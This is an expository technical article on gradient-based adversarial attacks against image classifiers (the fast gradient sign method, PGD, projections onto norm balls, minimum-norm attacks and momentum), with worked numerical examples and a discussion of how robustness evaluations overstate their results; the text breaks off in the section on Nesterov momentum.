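# Gradient-based search for adversarial inputs and the limits of the optimisation behind it

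## What the search is trying to find

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes from an MIT course by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), gives the standard example of a pig photograph that a network classifies as an airliner when noise too faint for a person to see is added. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, researchers had found such inputs for the linear classifiers in spam filters by 2004, and in 2013 Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, each with colleagues, independently found that following a gradient was an effective way to make them for neural networks.

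An attacker has to search for noise like that on the pig, because random noise fools a network only a small fraction of the time. To understand what guides the search, we need to know a little about what a classifier computes.

An image classifier takes in a list of pixel values, which can be scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and combines them with its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It outputs a raw score for each class, called a logit, and its answer is the class with the highest logit. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a picture of a cat the logits 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and −1.0 for truck. Its answer is "cat". The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest of the other logits, so here it is 1.0. When the margin is negative, the answer is wrong.

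A loss is a single number that measures how badly the output fits the correct label. The most common loss is cross-entropy, which turns the logits into probabilities (by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials) and then takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. For the cat picture, that probability is 0.71 and the loss is 0.35.

The gradient of the loss gives, for each number one might change, how fast the loss rises as that number rises. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, changing them to lower the loss on fixed images. An attack instead keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input to change the pixels so that the loss rises. Tiny changes to each pixel can be enough because their effects add up over many pixels. In a linear model, which just adds up weighted pixels, shifting every pixel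 by ε in the direction that raises the loss changes the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and with thousands of pixels that sum is usually large.

### The constrained problem

Without a limit on the change the task would be trivial, since an attacker could replace the cat with a truck. So the attack is a constrained problem. For an original input x with correct label y, and a network with weights θ, find the change δ that solves

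maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The two conditions together define the allowed set. The number ε is the budget, and the bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of the change. Most work uses the infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The next most common is the 2-norm, which is Euclidean distance. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of networks built to resist attack, sets the infinity-norm budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet (larger photographs), so a pixel value may move by at most eight or four of its 255 brightness steps. Researchers choose these budgets so that the true label should survive any permitted change. A budget that is too large makes the question meaningless. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues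 (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that anyone who may move each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey.

The attacker wants a negative margin, but the optimisation problem is to maximise a loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore call the loss a surrogate. A higher loss does not always mean a lower margin. If an attack moves the cat picture's logits to 1.4, 1.6 and −1.0, the classifier answers "dog" and the loss is 0.84. If it moves them to 1.4, 1.3 and 1.3, the classifier still answers "cat", although the loss is higher, at 1.03.

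An attack of this form is untargeted, because any wrong answer counts as a success. A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong class. It minimises the loss on the target label instead of maximising the loss on the true one, as Jung and Szyller (2026) describe in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*.

Computing the gradient requires the network's weights. Attacks that assume full knowledge of the model are called white-box attacks, and according to NIST, the main reason for studying them is to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and read the answers. The attacker can still use gradients by training a substitute network, attacking it with full access, and sending the results to the real target in the hope that they transfer. Transferred attacks work, but less well. Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10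 network that they had trained to resist attacks and that classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps and after each one moves the input to the nearest point in the allowed set. Seven steps reduced accuracy to 50.0% when computed on the network itself, to 64.2% when computed on an independently trained copy, and only to 86.0% when computed on a copy trained only on ordinary images.

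### What a failed search proves

A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, since anyone can feed it the altered picture, measure the change and confirm the mistake. When an attack fails, either the classifier is robust on that image or the attack was too weak, and the failure alone doesn't show which, as Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) stress in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*.

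If an attack breaks 40 of 100 test images that a classifier labels correctly, the attack's success rate is 40%. The classifier's robust accuracy, the share of images that it labels correctly and the attack fails to break, is 60%. The two figures add up to 100% only because the classifier made no mistakes before the attack. If it had mislabelled 10 images and the attack had broken 40 of the other 90, robust accuracy would be 50% and the success rate 44%. In the first case, the 40 broken images are certainly vulnerable. This attack failed on the other 60, but another might succeed, so the true share of robust images could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

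So the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A second attack that breaks five of the remaining 60 images lowers the bound to 55%, and no attack can raise it. A lower bound requires certificates, which are proofs that no permitted change alters the answer on a given image. With certificates for 35 of the images, the true robust accuracy would lie between 35% and 55%. Croce and colleagues leave certificates out of their leaderboard because these lower bounds are often far below the true robustness, especially for networks that were not trained for certification.

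Mądry and colleagues' results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, show how much the bound can change for the same network. The budget was 0.3 per pixel throughout, and each restart is a run from a new random starting point.

| Attack on the same network | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| One gradient step | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, one run | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one run | 91.8% |
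| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |

If the evaluation had stopped at the first attack, the result would have been 95.6%. The table also doesn't rule out that further attacks could bring the figure below 89.3%.

This matters in practice because published evaluations have repeatedly overstated robustness. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, observed that others quickly refute most papers proposing a defence. Croce and Hein then ran AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

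Zimmermann and colleagues found a way to detect a weak attack without first devising a stronger one. They replace the last layer of a defended network with one trained to distinguish between points well inside the permitted distance and points at its edge, so the edge points are adversarial examples by construction. If the attack from the original evaluation cannot find any on this modified network, its failure on the real one is little evidence that the defence works, though the defence may still be good. The evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed this test. Later attacks had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and the other two also broke when the team examined them closely.

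*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack. The model got 6.4% of the images wrong before any attack, and AutoAttack caused errors on about another 18%. The 75.28% figure is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, attacks the current network on each batch of images, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem: choose θ to minimise the average, over the data, of the maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y). The inner maximum is exactly the attack described above, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on its results, so the defence is weak if the search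 is poor. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with a one-step attack and a large budget, the networks learned to handle that attack's narrow range of outputs but showed no robustness to PGD. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 models with conventionally trained networks of the same or a similar design and found the robust models less accurate by 7.6 percentage points on average.

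### Signs, saddle points and the two PGDs

Two research communities meet in this subject, and their vocabularies clash in three places.

Attack papers usually maximise, while papers on optimisation theory minimise. Maximising L is the same as minimising −L, since local maxima of L are local minima of −L and the two functions have the same saddle points. The terminology is inconsistent, though. The "descent" in projected gradient descent (PGD) comes from the minimising convention, and Mądry and colleagues explain their attack as descent "on the negative loss function". *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (2025) uses the more literal name, projected gradient ascent. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) writes the attack as a minimisation because it starts from the targeted case, and flips the sign for the untargeted one. NIST describes PGD simply as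 minimising the loss, which is right for a targeted attack but backwards for the usual untargeted one.

"Saddle point" has two meanings. Mądry and colleagues use "saddle point problem" for the whole min-max problem of adversarial training, in which the weights are adjusted to lower the loss and the perturbation is chosen to raise it. In optimisation theory, for example in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2019), a saddle point is a point with zero gradient that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum. An attack keeps the weights fixed, so only the second kind of saddle point can slow it.

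The abbreviation is the most misleading of the three. Jin and colleagues use "PGD" to mean perturbed gradient descent, which adds random noise when the gradient is small and, in their setting, has no allowed set to project onto. *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (2023) has a theorem headed "PGD escapes strict saddle points", which is about this method and not the attack. It is safer to write perturbed gradient descent out in full and keep PGD for projected gradient descent.

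### How a search can fail

Whatever the cause, a failed search ends the same way, with the steps used up and the image still correctly labelled. The search may have had no usable gradient, stalled at a saddle point, climbed to a poor local maximum, or taken too few steps or steps of the wrong size. There may also have been no adversarial example to find.

Gradients become unusable when part of the model is not differentiable or causes numerical problems, making the computed gradient zero or undefined. Randomness inside the model can have a similar effect, because the gradient then exists but does not point in a useful direction. Pintor and colleagues, who sorted attack failures into six types, detect the first problem by checking for zero gradients and the second by measuring how much the loss varies with tiny changes to the input. An attacker can sometimes avoid the problematic component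 by attacking a substitute model without it, but the resulting input may fool only the substitute.

At a saddle point the gradient also vanishes, but some direction still leads upward. At a local maximum every small move lowers the objective, though a higher point may lie further away. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* notes that the landscapes of networks made of linear pieces may contain both. Pintor and colleagues check for bad local optima by removing the perturbation budget. The allowed set then contains pictures of every class, so adversarial examples certainly exist, and if the attack still fails, the search is the cause. None of their six types of attack failure is a saddle point, which may mean that saddles seldom stop attacks or only that they are hard to recognise.

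A search can also fail because it takes too few steps. Pintor and colleagues cite two flawed evaluations that used only 7 and 10 steps of PGD. The number needed varies enormously. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of three steps to fool an undefended ImageNet network, while some images take thousands. Several popular attack libraries also had a programming error that made them return the last point of a run even when an earlier one had already fooled the model.

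The remaining case is an image with no adversarial example within the budget. Defenders hope for this case, but a gradient search cannot confirm it. Doldo and colleagues, who come closest, found that PGD with a fixed step size often starts to cycle on robust images. Once it returns to a point it has already visited, it must repeat the same steps forever, which proves that the run will never succeed. A search from another starting point or with another step size could still succeed. Ruling that out takes a complete verifier, a program that, given enough time, either finds an adversarial example in the allowed set or proves that there is none.

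## The gradient step and the projection onto the allowed set

In PGD, the gradient step and the projection onto the allowed set both depend on the norm used to measure the change to the input, so each norm has its own version of the attack.

### The best single step

Close to an image x, the loss behaves almost like a linear function. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, then

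L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ,

where g·δ multiplies each entry of the gradient by the change in that pixel value and adds up the results. An attacker who trusts this approximation only has to make g·δ as large as the budget permits.

Under the infinity norm, every pixel value may move by up to ε whatever the others do, so the attacker can choose each change separately. The best choice is +ε where the gradient is positive and −ε where it is negative:

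δ = ε · sign(g), with predicted gain ε‖g‖₁.

Here ‖g‖₁ is the 1-norm of g, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this step as the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one gradient computation.

Under the 2-norm, the pixels share a single budget, and a large change to one leaves less for the rest. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that g·δ is at most ‖g‖₂ times ‖δ‖₂, with equality only when δ points in the same direction as g. The best step therefore follows the gradient itself, rescaled to length ε:

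δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂, with predicted gain ε‖g‖₂.

*A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) calls this version the fast gradient method.

Suppose an image has three pixel values, (0.20, 0.50, 0.98), the gradient is (0.9, −0.1, 0.4) and the budget is 0.03. The 1-norm of the gradient is 1.4 and its 2-norm is 0.990.

| | Infinity norm | 2-norm |
|---|---|---|
| Change | (0.030, −0.030, 0.030) | (0.0273, −0.0030, 0.0121) |
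| New pixels | (0.230, 0.470, 1.010) | (0.2273, 0.4970, 0.9921) |
| After clipping to 0–1 | (0.230, 0.470, 1.000) | no change needed |
| Predicted gain before clipping | 0.0420 | 0.0297 |
| Predicted gain after clipping | 0.0380 | 0.0297 |

The second pixel hardly affects the loss. The infinity-norm step still moves it by the full 0.03, because no other pixel could use that allowance, while the 2-norm step barely moves it and concentrates the change on the first pixel. Clipping the third pixel from 1.01 to 1.00 reduces the infinity-norm step's predicted gain by 0.004, but the clipped step is still the best permitted one for the linearised loss, since both limits apply to each pixel separately. A clipped 2-norm step may not be the best permitted one, because other pixels could have used the allowance that clipping leaves unused.

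For the same ε, the infinity norm permits a wider range of changes than any other p-norm. Its allowed set is a box whose sides lie at distance ε from the centre, which contains the 2-norm ball of radius ε. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) gives this wider range as the reason many studies adopt the infinity norm. But researchers don't use the same ε for the two norms. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) attacked CIFAR-10 networks with claimed robustness at 8/255, or about 0.03, in the infinity norm and at 0.5 in the 2-norm.

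### Why many tiny changes add up

As in a linear model, the infinity-norm gain ε‖g‖₁ grows with the number of pixel values. If the gradient has n entries of average size m, the gain is εmn. A 299 by 299 colour photograph has 268,203 pixel values. With a budget of 4/255 and an average entry size of only 0.001, the predicted rise in the loss is about 4.2.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the linearised loss, because its effects mostly cancel. If each pixel value moves up or down by 4/255 at random, the expected change is zero. If all the gradient entries have the same size, the typical change is εm√n, or about 0.008, roughly 500 times smaller than the change from the aligned step.

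Experiments show a similar contrast between adversarial changes and random noise. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reduced a small MNIST network's accuracy on its training images to zero with changes that averaged 0.065 per pixel (root mean square). Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused the same network no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused 4.3%. Random noise is also a poor substitute for adversarial examples in training. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with ±ε added to each pixel at random, it still misclassified 86.2% of fast gradient sign examples, against 89.4% for a network with no such training. Training on fast gradient sign examples lowered the figure to 17.9%.

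The fast gradient sign method relies on a linear approximation, but it is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, because no other change within the budget increases the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression model misclassified 1.6% of unaltered handwritten 3s and 7s from MNIST, and 99% after the step with ε = 0.25. That is a large budget, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so people can still read the digits.

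Neural networks can be close to linear. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, followed the straight line from an image to an adversarial example for 1,000 MNIST and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and found that the target class's logit rose almost linearly along it, with a correlation above 0.9. However, they had already found the right direction by a long search. The gradient at the original image may not point that way, and a longer step in the wrong direction helps little. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, applied the fast gradient sign method to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. A budget of 2 brightness steps out of 255 halved the network's accuracy. Accuracy then stayed roughly level until the budget reached 32, and fell towards zero only as the noise began to obscure the picture.

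### From one step to many

Kurakin and colleagues' remedy was to take many short steps and recompute the gradient after each one, so that the attack relies on each linear approximation only over a short distance. Their basic iterative method starts at the original image, x₀ = x, and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ)),

where gₜ is the gradient at the current image xₜ and α is the step size. The clipping moves any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value, or outside the valid range, back to the nearest permitted value. They set α to one brightness step and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16. This rule lets a pixel reach the edge of its range with a few steps to spare. The method outperformed the single step for budgets below 48, but larger budgets brought no further improvement.

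Mądry and colleagues wrote the same update in the language of constrained optimisation:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))).

The symbol Π stands for projection onto the allowed set. Their paper prints the gradient at x, but it must be taken at xₜ, because otherwise every step would use the same direction. For the infinity norm, the projection is the same as Kurakin and colleagues' clipping. According to *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the only difference between the basic iterative method and PGD is that PGD starts from a random point in the allowed set.

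For a 2-norm budget, the attack replaces sign(g) with g/‖g‖₂. In both cases, the step is the solution to the linearised problem for that norm, with α in place of ε. The projected gradient method in optimisation textbooks adds a multiple of the raw gradient instead, so its steps shrink where the gradient is small. Input gradients can be so small that Yang and colleagues tried step sizes from 1 to 30,000 and beyond to make raw-gradient steps work. The sign step avoids this problem because its size is the same whether a gradient entry is large or tiny, but this also means that the steps do not shrink near a maximum. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) describes the sign step as a gradient step with each entry divided by its absolute value, and notes that this rule can fail to converge even on convex problems, the easiest kind to minimise.

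### Computing the projection

Under the infinity norm, the budget and the pixel range combine into one interval for each pixel. The change δᵢ to a pixel with original value xᵢ must lie between max(−ε, −xᵢ) and min(ε, 1 − xᵢ). For the third pixel of the example, with value 0.98 and budget 0.03, the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.02. Moving each δᵢ to the nearest point of its interval gives the exact projection. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) proves that applying the two limits one after the other, in either order, gives the same answer.

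Projecting onto the 2-norm ball alone is just as easy. If the change is longer than ε, the program multiplies all of it by ε/‖δ‖₂, and otherwise it keeps the change as it is. The pixels must also stay between 0 and 1, which complicates the projection. Rescaling the change and then clipping the pixels always satisfies both limits, because the original values are already in that range and so clipping never lengthens the change. The reverse order also satisfies both, because shrinking the change moves each clipped pixel towards its original value and so keeps it in range. However, Liang and colleagues show that neither order gives the nearest permitted point in general.

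A two-pixel example shows the difference. The original values are (0.50, 0.98), the 2-norm budget is 0.05, and the gradient step would change them by (0.06, 0.08). The second pixel can rise by at most 0.02.

| Method | Resulting change | Length of the change | Distance from the proposed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale, then clip | (0.0300, 0.0200) | 0.0361 | 0.0671 |
| Clip, then rescale | (0.0474, 0.0158) | 0.0500 | 0.0654 |
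| Nearest permitted point | (0.0458, 0.0200) | 0.0500 | 0.0617 |

Rescaling before clipping allots part of the budget to an increase in the second pixel that clipping then removes, so more than a quarter of the budget goes unused. Further steps recover only part of this. If the gradient and the proposed move stay the same, the search settles at (0.0343, 0.0200), with a fifth of the budget still unused. With steps a tenth as long, it settles at (0.0435, 0.0200), so the error matters less when the steps are short.

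To find the nearest point, a program has to solve for both limits at once, as *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) does. For the 2-norm, it still shrinks the change by a common factor and then clips it, but it chooses the factor so that the *clipped* change uses the whole budget. Here the factor is 0.76 instead of 0.5, and the program can find it by bisection. AutoAttack's version of PGD saves computation by clipping first and rescaling afterwards, which Liang and colleagues found to be a much better approximation than the reverse order. Limits on the 1-norm, or on the number of changed pixels, need other projections.

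### What projection does to the path

Projection discards the part of a step that would leave the allowed set. Suppose the three-pixel search has reached (0.23, 0.47, 1.00), where every pixel is at a limit, and the gradient is still (0.9, −0.1, 0.4). A step with α = 0.01 leads to (0.24, 0.46, 1.01), and the projection returns all three pixels to where they were. The search does not move, even though the gradient is no smaller than before. If the gradient changes to (0.9, 0.2, 0.4), the next step moves the second pixel to 0.48 and leaves the other two unchanged, so the search moves along an edge of the box.

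On the surface of a 2-norm ball, rescaling similarly cancels the outward part of the step, and the sideways part moves the search along the surface. When the gradient points straight outward, the step has no sideways part and the search stops.

A point like this, from which no permitted direction improves the loss to first order, is called a first-order stationary point. The gradient at such a point must be zero in the interior of the allowed set, but it can be large at the edge. A large gradient therefore doesn't show that the search can still improve, and an attacker has to check whether any permitted move has a positive predicted gain. A search that stops at such a point has not necessarily failed. If the loss were linear, the corner at (0.23, 0.47, 1.00) would be the best point in the allowed set.

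Most pixels reach their limits quickly. Yang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with seven steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255. After the first step, 31.7% of the pixels were at the edge of the budget, and after the seventh, 86.9% were. A pixel at the edge moves again only if its gradient changes sign. When some pixels are stuck at the edge and others can still move, the actual step is shorter than the proposed one and, as *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) notes, no longer points along the gradient.

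Yang and colleagues used these measurements to explain why sign steps beat raw-gradient steps under the infinity norm. With raw gradients, only 59.1% of the pixels reached the limit, many stayed near zero, and the network kept 44.54% accuracy, compared with 43.19% under sign steps. They argue that raw steps move most pixels too little, and that clipping erases the information about size that was supposed to be their advantage. To keep that information, they store a second, unclipped copy of the change. At each step they compute the gradient at the clipped image but add it to the unclipped copy. A pixel whose stored value has gone far past the limit stays at the limit until later gradients have undone the excess, so a brief change in the gradient's sign no longer moves it.

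This reduced accuracy slightly further, to 42.88%. Across 19 combinations of network and budget, the method matched PGD in two and beat it in the rest, but never by more than 1.2 percentage points. So clipping discards useful information, though on these networks an attacker loses little by ignoring that information. The paper's theoretical support is weaker than its experiments, because its theorem, which is for a network with one hidden layer, only puts an upper limit on how much the loss can rise in a step. That limit grows with the size of the change, so small changes cannot raise the loss much, but the theorem doesn't show that large changes will.

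### Searching for the smallest change

Attackers can also leave the budget open and look for the smallest change that succeeds:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the network misclassifying x + δ, with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The older form of the problem is to find the smallest adversarial change to each image. One search per image is then enough to estimate robust accuracy at every budget. If the smallest changes found for five images are 0.01, 0.02, 0.035, 0.05 and 0.08, robust accuracy is 60% at a budget of 0.03 and 40% at a budget of 0.04. These figures are upper bounds because each distance found is equal to or larger than the true minimum, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues note in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026).

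The search now has to end in the region where the network gives a wrong answer. That region has no simple formula, so a program cannot project onto it as it can onto a box or a ball.

In the first attack on neural networks, Szegedy and colleagues replaced the hard requirement with a weighted sum that penalises the size of the change. They minimised c‖δ‖ plus the loss on a chosen wrong label, and repeated this for different values of c to find the smallest change that still produced that label. For each c they used a version of L-BFGS, an optimisation algorithm that estimates curvature from successive gradients, that keeps the pixels in range by itself. The method would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex, but for neural networks it gives only an approximation. It is also slow, because every value of c requires a new optimisation.

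**Jumps to the boundary.** *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses the linear approximation to estimate the distance to the nearest decision boundary. For each wrong class, it divides the gap between the correct logit and that class's logit by the norm of the gap's gradient. A gap of 1.0 with a gradient of 2-norm 2 gives an estimated distance of 0.5, while a gap of 1.5 with a gradient of 2-norm 5 gives only 0.3, so the nearest boundary need not belong to the runner-up class. The attack moves the input to the nearest estimated boundary, recomputes the gaps and gradients there, and repeats until the predicted class changes. It then enlarges the total change by 2% to make sure the input crosses the boundary.

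For an infinity-norm search, DeepFool divides the margin by the gradient's 1-norm and moves every pixel up or down by the result. The step has the same form as the fast gradient sign step, but its length depends on the margin instead of a budget. If the margin of the three-pixel image were 0.028 and fell at the rates (0.9, −0.1, 0.4), the estimated distance would be 0.028/1.4 = 0.02, and the step would move the image to (0.22, 0.48, 1.00).

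On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, DeepFool's changes were about 25 times smaller than those of the fast gradient sign method, and on the smaller datasets they were roughly four to five times smaller. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers compared the methods. They measured size in the 2-norm, for which sign steps are inefficient, and gave the fast gradient sign method one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. The comparison with the L-BFGS attack is fairer. DeepFool found slightly smaller changes than L-BFGS and was much faster, taking 0.11 seconds instead of more than 4 for an image on one MNIST network. DeepFool does not guarantee the smallest change, since each jump only aims at the boundary nearest the current point. Its formulas also ignore the pixel range. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) corrects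 this by projecting onto the linearised boundary and the pixel range together. That attack, FAB, is one of the four in AutoAttack.

Carlini and Wagner returned to the weighted sum, but put the constant on the other term. They minimise the size of the change plus c times a function that is zero or negative exactly when the attack succeeds. The choice of that function made up to a threefold difference in the quality of the results. A very small c leaves the image nearly unchanged, while a very large c drives the search towards any misclassification, even one that requires a large change. They therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works. On MNIST, the change found with that c was within 5% of the smallest they found with any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

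They enforce the pixel range without clipping, by writing each pixel of the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w. The hyperbolic tangent always lies between −1 and 1, so every w gives a valid pixel. They had two reasons to avoid clipping. Clipping the image after each step interferes with algorithms that remember earlier steps, such as those with momentum. Putting the clipping inside the objective has a different drawback: once a variable has gone past the limit, small changes to it have no effect, so its gradient is zero and it can get stuck there. (Yang and colleagues' unclipped copy avoids this trap, because they use the gradient at the clipped image.)

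Carlini and Wagner's measurements give little support to the first worry. With their best objective and a randomly chosen target class, the average 2-norm of the perturbation was 3.47 with the change of variables, 3.41 with clipping after each step, and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective. All three methods always succeeded. The ordinary projection onto the pixel range, clipping after each step, therefore did at least as well as the more elaborate change of variables.

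The attack as a whole was still a large advance. It succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first and that had reportedly cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. But it required a lot of computation. The comparison of objectives used 20 values of c for each image, with 10,000 steps for each value.

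The fast minimum-norm attack of Pintor, Brendel and colleagues projects onto a ball whose radius ε it adjusts at each iteration. Until the attack finds its first adversarial example, it sets ε to the size of the current change plus a DeepFool-style estimate of the remaining distance to the boundary. After that, it shrinks ε by a small percentage whenever the current image is adversarial and enlarges it by a small percentage whenever it is not. Once ε is set, the attack takes a gradient step to lower the margin, projects the result onto the ball, and clips the pixels to their allowed range. The search moves back and forth across the boundary, with both the adjustments to ε and the gradient steps shrinking over time. The attack returns the smallest successful change it has found.

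An earlier attack, DDN, used a changing radius, but only for the 2-norm, and it always rescaled the change to lie on the surface of the ball. The newer attack projects only when the change is too large, which lets it work with other norms. In the paper's tests, it was faster than existing minimum-change attacks under the infinity norm and mostly found changes that were as small or smaller. Under the 2-norm, it performed about as well as the best of them. The newer attack needs no search over c, and each step takes little more computation than a step of PGD.

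Liang and colleagues argue that evaluators should measure the smallest change that fools a network rather than its robust accuracy at one fixed budget, because the usual budgets have no firm justification and a network that is more robust at one budget can be less robust at another. Scionis and colleagues found that such reversals are common. When they moved the 2-norm budget away from the RobustBench value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking. They also combined several minimum-change attacks and compared the combination with AutoAttack on 13 defences that they had not used to choose the attacks. Under the 2-norm, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 with 4,000 passes through the network per image, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Under the infinity norm, it did so on up to 10. Their score covers the whole range of budgets, so it favours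 attacks that do well at all of them over AutoAttack, which targets one.

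## Momentum and the choice of step size

PGD chooses the direction of each step from the gradient at the current image alone, and every step has the same length. Both choices can waste computation. A pixel whose gradient keeps changing sign moves back and forth. Momentum, which combines the current gradient with earlier ones, mainly addresses this problem. A search with long steps can also jump over a maximum repeatedly, and shrinking the steps addresses this.

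### Heavy-ball momentum

The oldest form of momentum, which Boris Polyak published in 1964, treats the search like a heavy ball that keeps part of its speed as it rolls. Li (2021), in *Adversarial examples attack based on random warm restart mechanism*, gives the update for minimisation. For maximisation it becomes

vₜ₊₁ = μvₜ + ηgₜ

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + vₜ₊₁

where gₜ is the gradient at xₜ, v is the velocity and η sets the scale of the steps. The decay factor μ is the share of the old velocity that carries over into the next step.

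Heavy-ball momentum lengthens steps in directions where successive gradients have the same sign and shortens them where the sign alternates. If the gradient stays at g, the velocity grows towards ηg/(1 − μ), where η is the step size and μ is the momentum coefficient. With μ = 0.9, that is ten times the step of plain gradient ascent. If the gradient alternates between g and −g, the size of the velocity settles at ηg/(1 + μ), about half a plain step.

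### The momentum iterative method

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added momentum to Kurakin and colleagues' basic iterative method. Their attack won both the untargeted and the targeted attack contests at that year's NIPS machine-learning conference. It starts from the original image x₀ = x with an empty sum m₀ = 0, sets the step size to α = ε/T for a run of T steps, and repeats two lines:

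mₜ₊₁ = μmₜ + gₜ/‖gₜ‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(mₜ₊₁)

The first line divides the new gradient by its 1-norm and adds it to the decayed sum of earlier ones. Without the division, one large gradient could outweigh all the others, because gradients vary widely in scale from step to step. With μ = 0 the attack is the basic iterative method. With μ = 1 it gives every past gradient equal weight, and above 1 it gives older gradients more weight than newer ones. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 and found that the examples transferred best to other networks at about μ = 1.

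The second line uses only the sign of the sum. Since T steps of length ε/T add up to at most ε, the search cannot leave the infinity-norm ball and needs clipping only to the valid pixel range. But with steps this short, a pixel reaches the edge of its budget only if all T steps move it in the same direction. If three steps out of ten go the other way, its final change is 0.4ε.

Taking the sign also stops heavy-ball momentum from lengthening the steps. The table shows two pixels over six steps with μ = 1. Normalised gradients are in millionths, a realistic scale because the average entry for a 299 by 299 colour photograph is 3.7 millionths. Positions are in units of α. For simplicity, the table uses the same gradients for both versions of the attack, although in a real attack they would differ once the two paths separated.

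| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pixel A:** gradient | 4 | 3 | −2 | −1 | −6 | −3 |
| Sum of gradients | 4 | 7 | 5 | 4 | −2 | −5 |
| Position without momentum | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Position with momentum | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| **Pixel B:** gradient | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Sum of gradients | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Position without momentum | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
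| Position with momentum | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Every move has length α, with or without momentum. Momentum only delays changes of direction, separately for each pixel. Pixel A's gradient turns negative at step 3, but its running sum of gradients stays positive until step 5. Pixel B's sum never changes sign, so the pixel climbs steadily to the edge of the budget instead of moving back and forth near its starting value. The delay helps for pixel B, whose gradient is positive on average. It may hurt for pixel A, which finishes above its original value although its last four gradients were all negative.

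### Nesterov's look-ahead

Yurii Nesterov's version of momentum computes the gradient at the point to which the old velocity alone would carry the search:

vₜ₊₁ = μvₜ + η∇L(xₜ + μvₜ)

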